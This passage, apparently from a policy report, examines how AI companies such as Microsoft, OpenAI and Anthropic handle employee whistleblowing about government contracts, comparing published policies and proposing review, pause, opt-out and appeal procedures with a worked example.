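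The federal government has asked for a different set of controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, the parent of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls that monitor what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them.

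According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since accepted deadlines. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for the controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

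None of the accord's four layers is a channel for staff. The controls cover a model's capabilities and behaviour, such as hacking or help with chemical weapons, but barely cover what a customer does with it. Companies could build on the layers by having the board committee hear employees' appeals and the auditor check whether anyone answers their reports. The government would be a poor judge of such disputes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

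### What the companies have published

Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, has the channel best suited to disputes over government work. In November 2025, about six weeks after the company cut off some services to Israel's Ministry of Defense, Microsoft president Brad Smith announced a Trusted Technology Review section in its reporting portal. In a message obtained by GeekWire, Smith invited employees to report, anonymously if they wish, practices they believe may violate the company's policies on developing and deploying technology. Microsoft's usual ban on retaliation applies.

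Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, confirms that the channel is running. A group called Trusted Technology operates the portal, follows up on reports and sends them to other teams where appropriate. Microsoft also plans to cover the channel in its annual staff training. Employees can report a lawful use if they think it breaks company policy. Neither document sets a deadline for an answer, provides for an appeal or gives the number of reports made.

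OpenAI has published much more detail. It opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in April 2024, according to its background page, and issued an expanded policy in January 2026. The policy divides concerns into two kinds (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct includes any breach of the law or company policy. An "AI Safety Concern" is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Examples include weak protection against known misuse and features that could enable privacy violations.

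The company handles reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team asks specialists whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can refer the matter to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this review has no deadline and isn't a formal investigation.

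If the right managers considered a government contract carefully before they signed it, Compliance can close an engineer's case against it without deciding whether the concern was justified. This could disappoint the engineer. It is understandable, since a compliance officer shouldn't be setting defence policy, but the engineer may have evidence that the managers never saw.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that advises AI staff. It had made 13 recommendations on the earlier policy and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight, including three of the five it considered critical.

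AIWI also compared the policy with SB 53 and found that OpenAI had not committed in writing to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, annual notices of employees' rights or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these in practice. The assessment is a preliminary review of the written policy, so it does not show how OpenAI has treated people who reported concerns.

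Anthropic has published a narrower policy. In November 2025, *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more soon. Anthropic did list three channels for employees to report AI safety concerns, with confidentiality protections.

The following month Anthropic published a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks from its models. The reporting policy's main limitation is its partial coverage, as the title of AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) indicates. Anthropic's rules against surveillance are in its usage policy, so an engineer who thought a government contract broke one of them would probably have to use the company's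 more general channels.

According to AIWI, neither Google DeepMind nor xAI had published a whistleblowing policy as of January 2026. xAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, because job applicants might want to read the policy before they join, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing it. Without a public policy, staff and the public have little reason to assume that either company's procedure is better than OpenAI's, though the lack of one doesn't show that it is worse.

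### Scope and reviewers

A company has to decide whether its channel will accept complaints about lawful uses. A channel that accepts only suspected crimes gives reviewers a clear test and a manageable number of cases, but it is useless in variants B and C of the filter example. If the channel accepts any objection to any customer, reviewers will spend much of their time on arguments about foreign policy that they can't settle.

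A sensible compromise is to examine a lawful use when an employee can point to a company rule it breaks or to evidence its approvers didn't have. In variant C, the engineer's examples of merged records would qualify. An employee who objects to intelligence work in general would not meet this standard, but could still ask to work on something else.

The people who review a concern should not stand to gain from the sale. A sales director who negotiated a contract, and whose bonus may depend on it, is badly placed to judge whether the company should have signed it. The engineer who wrote the privacy review for Google's Dragonfly project said that the executive in charge of Google's Chinese operations wanted the review to be a formality.

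Company lawyers have a different conflict of interest. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that these lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. A compliance team is usually a better choice, but AIWI could not tell from OpenAI's policy how independent Compliance is from the legal department and senior executives. It would help if its head reported to a board committee and only that committee could dismiss them.

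Reviewers who are independent of the sales team may not understand the client's needs, so the sales team should give evidence but have no vote. The reviewers would establish the facts and decide whether the company is following its own rules. Management would decide what to do about the contract, so staff could raise concerns but not block it.

Companies can also review contracts before signing them, when changing plans disrupts the client least. Microsoft is revising its pre-contract review for national security work. It also plans to review such work periodically as circumstances change, which makes sense because a project that begins with translation can later expand into targeting. Google reportedly left a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, so such reviews may sometimes change a company's decision.

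### Anonymity and secret contracts

Anonymity works better in a large company than in a small team with security clearances. OpenAI says it can't use a report's metadata to identify an anonymous sender. But if only two engineers maintain a filter, a manager who reads a complaint about it can guess who sent it without any metadata. Anonymity can also make a later retaliation claim harder to prove.

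In a small team, confidential reports, where the reviewer knows who made the report but doesn't tell the manager, may work better than anonymous ones. A reviewer could also disguise the source by inspecting several projects at once, or by making spot checks routine so that an inspection doesn't imply a complaint. These methods take time, and they still fail if the report contains a detail that only one person knew.

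OpenAI's policy allows only people with a strict need to know to learn of a report. In the European Union, OpenAI also promises not to reveal the reporter's identity to anyone except authorized staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. AIWI noted that this promise appears only in the policy's European appendix. An engineer on a classified American project would seem to need the same protection at least as much.

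Secret contracts also need reviewers who can lawfully read them. The government grants clearances and decides who needs to know about a project, so a client could in principle limit who examines complaints about its own contract. OpenAI's main policy has no procedure for classified information. Before work begins, a company should have at least two people outside the project team cleared to review it, in case one is on leave or is the subject of the complaint. The contract should guarantee their access. Clearing two reviewers could be a serious expense for a small contractor.

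In Israel or Britain, secrecy laws can also forbid an employee with a government security clearance to tell the company's foreign head office what a client is doing. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* reports that Microsoft's June 2026 changes include a review of this problem. Microsoft says it will keep following each country's clearance laws while giving its employees clearer guidance. If a country's law prevents any useful report to head office, guidance won't solve the problem, and the company would have to decide whether it can responsibly sell the service there.

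### Deadlines and the power to pause

Reviewers should give a preliminary answer before a change takes effect and can finish the full inquiry later. OpenAI's 30-day limit is reasonable for investigating past misconduct, but in the filter example the manager wants the cut-off raised by Friday, and in 30 days the agency could have compiled thousands of profiles.

Reviewers should also explain their decision to the employee. On secret work, they may only be able to say that someone with access to the contract examined the concern and that the change will go ahead. Even this is better than silence, because the employee then knows that the internal review is over and can decide whether to report to an inspector general.

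Reviewing a complaint can take time, so someone needs the power to pause the work. Otherwise, a manager could make the change before the review is finished. But if every engineer could pause any project indefinitely, one person could block a contract. The reviewer could instead have the power to hold a change for two working days, with a senior executive's written approval needed for any longer delay. Neither Microsoft's documents nor OpenAI's policy mentions such a power.

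When a reviewer delays the loosening of a safeguard, the client keeps the service it already has. Switching off a service that soldiers are using is far more dangerous, and a reviewer shouldn't be able to do that alone. During Dragonfly, Google's privacy staff did get a working system shut down, but it was an internal data tool for a search engine that had not launched.

### Moving to other work

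A company can also let employees decline work it could legally require. In 2018, when some Microsoft employees opposed the company's bid for a Pentagon cloud contract, Brad Smith wrote publicly that Microsoft supported employees who wanted to move to a different project or team for any reason. His statement showed goodwill but did not promise a transfer to everyone who asked.

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct. This goes further than California's right to refuse illegal work, because the policy counts breaches of company policy as misconduct. In variant B, an OpenAI engineer could argue that raising the cut-off would break OpenAI's own rules. The company could answer that management authorized an exception when it signed the contract. AIWI warns that promises like this may not be legally enforceable, especially if an employment contract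 lets the company dismiss the employee at any time.

A useful opt-out would state that the employee keeps the same pay, grade and vesting schedule, and that managers may not count the request against them in a performance review. The company should also ask about objections before it assigns someone to a project. An engineer can't make an informed choice knowing only that a number has to change from 60 to 95, but the company can describe the work in general terms, such as "intelligence analysis for a government client", without naming a secret agency.

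Opt-outs are harder to accommodate when few people have the necessary skills or clearance. They can also make a project team less critical, because the people who stay are less likely to question what they see, so a company that offers transfers still needs a reviewer from outside the project. An engineer who transfers should be able to hand over evidence first, such as the test results in variant C.

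### Appeals and published figures

OpenAI's policy does not explain how an employee could appeal if Compliance rejects a concern. Appeals take time, and most employees whose concerns are rejected would want to appeal. A company could limit appeals to cases where there is new evidence, the reviewer had a conflict of interest, or nobody answered the original question.

A committee of independent directors could hear these appeals. Directors have the authority to overrule a chief executive, but they also want the company to make money and may have approved the contract. An outside body, such as a panel of retired judges and engineers with clearances, would be more independent but slower, and both the company and the client would have to trust it with secrets. A company could reserve it for the few complaints about the chief executive or the board.

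Published figures would let outsiders see whether anyone uses the channel. The most useful would be the number of reports about government work, the typical response time and the number of reports that led to a change. A company could also publish how many people left within a year of making a report. When the numbers are very small, it could combine several years or give a range so that nobody can use them to identify a person or a secret contract.

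Figures on the number of reports would need careful interpretation, because a company with none may have no problems or may have staff who are afraid to report them. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to report on the system's performance to the board, staff or the public, so outsiders can't yet make even a rough judgement from such figures.

### Evidence on whether channels work

The best large study of corporate hotlines, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analysed more than a million reports to hotlines that one provider ran for American companies. Companies whose staff made more reports tended to face fewer serious lawsuits and pay less in settlements. The hotlines may not be the reason, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. The reports mostly concerned ordinary workplace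 problems, so the study provides little evidence about disputes over lawful government contracts.

Employees often try internal channels before they go outside. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that three quarters of its whistleblower award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organization. Their internal reports had presumably not settled the matter, since they all went on to the SEC, and the figure leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem.

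AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues on federal whistleblower law, in which more than nine in ten cases of retaliation by companies involved people who had reported internally. AIWI takes this as a sign that reporting internally may increase an employee's risk. That may be true, but the figure alone doesn't show it. If most whistleblowers report internally, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if reporting internally is no riskier than reporting externally.

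In Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, protects only whistleblowers who have reported to the SEC. An employee who reports only to the company can still use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but loses Dodd-Frank's more generous remedies. Anyone with a concern about investor fraud should therefore see a lawyer before choosing a channel.

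There is little evidence about how AI staff view their employers' whistleblowing policies. AIWI says it has evidence that many employees of AI companies don't know, understand or trust these policies. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish them, and the employees who talk to it may be unusually worried. Still, its finding is plausible because few companies had published their policies.

### Do channels absorb dissent?

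Critics of internal channels suspect that companies use them to contain dissent. An angry employee fills in a form instead of signing a petition, and the company acknowledges the complaint but continues the contract. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, in which case "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable when employees can see how management reached the decision, but they usually can't when the contract is secret.

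Microsoft's experience partly supports the critics. After employees, shareholders and journalists raised concerns about its work for Israel's military, Microsoft commissioned a review. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the military had broken the company's terms of service. After the Guardian published an investigation that August, a second review found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account.

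A shareholders' briefing, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, argues that the first review should have found this evidence. The Guardian had relied partly on internal Microsoft documents and reported that some of the company's engineers knew the stored data included raw intelligence. The briefing was written to win votes for a shareholder proposal, which was a reason to present Microsoft's conduct in a bad light. But Microsoft's own account supports the briefing's main point. The second review was done without opening any of the customer's files, using business records that Microsoft already had in May.

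Trusted Technology Review did not exist at the time, so the engineers who knew about the data had no dedicated place to report it. With such a channel, the reviewers might have learned about the data months earlier. They might also have made the same mistake again, since Microsoft already knew that some of its staff were worried. Whoever examines a concern therefore needs the power to search internal records and interview the project's engineers, and shouldn't simply accept managers' assurances.

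Critics are right to suspect a channel that never changes a decision, which is why published results matter. Staff should also remain free to protest and to report to the authorities. Under OpenAI's policy, employees may go to a regulator or Congress without telling the company first. If a company ignored an internal report and then punished staff for taking the concern outside the company, the channel would leave them worse off.

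### Urgent defence work

Military clients may object that reviews will delay urgent work. A commander whose base is under attack can't wait two days for a compliance officer to read a policy. The objection is strongest when a filter unexpectedly blocks something soldiers need, such as a translation of an enemy's threat.

In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave Israel's government limited support outside its standard commercial terms to help rescue hostages. Microsoft says it approved some requests and refused others. It hasn't disclosed how many it refused or how long the decisions took, so the example shows only that a company can consider individual requests during a crisis.

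Most changes to a safeguard are less urgent than that. The Pentagon and Anthropic exchanged emails and contract drafts for about three months, so a two-day review would hardly have affected their timetable. For emergencies, a company could let a senior official at the client certify that delay would endanger lives. An engineer would then make the change at once, the reviewer would examine it within a few days, and the looser setting would expire unless someone renewed it. The certificate should name the official, which would discourage clients from calling every request an emergency.

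The company should write these rules, including the short review period, into its contract so that the client can plan for the review from the start. If the company instead promises to adjust a filter whenever the government asks, it may breach the contract when its reviewer pauses a change.

### Variant B in a well-designed channel

In variant B, the contract allows the profiling but the policy on the company's website still forbids it. Suppose that on Monday the manager asks the engineer to raise the cut-off from 60 to 95 by Friday, and that the company has a channel with the features described above.

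1. **Monday.** The engineer sends a confidential report to the compliance team. It links to the public policy, describes the instruction without naming the client and asks whether the company has approved an exception. The engineer doesn't have to prove that anything is illegal.
2. **Tuesday.** A cleared reviewer who has no part in the sale acknowledges the report. The reviewer pauses the change until Thursday evening, and the agency keeps the service it already has.
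3. **Wednesday.** The reviewer reads the contract, interviews the manager and asks the company's lawyers how the agency obtained the data. They confirm that the purchase was legal. The reviewer also finds that nobody has published an exception to the policy's ban on tracking people without their consent.
4. **Thursday.** The reviewer tells management that the profiling would make the public policy false. Management can ask the agency to accept the stricter filter, or it can change the policy and go ahead. It chooses to change the policy, and publishes a general exception for lawful government analysis of purchased data without naming the agency.
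5. **Friday.** The reviewer explains the decision to the engineer, who still dislikes the work and asks to leave the project. A colleague raises the cut-off, and the engineer moves to another team with the same pay and grade.
6. **The next quarter.** The directors receive a summary of the case. The engineer may appeal to their committee if the reviewer ignored evidence, but not merely because management kept the contract. Compliance checks the engineer's next performance review for signs of retaliation.
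7. **The end of the year.** The company includes the case in its published figures as a concern about government work that led to a change of policy.

If the agency insisted that even a general exception would reveal too much, management would have to withdraw or narrow the published ban, because it could not honestly leave the promise unchanged on its website. If management left it unchanged, the reviewer would take the matter to the board committee, and the engineer could ask a lawyer whether the false promise had illegally deceived customers or investors.
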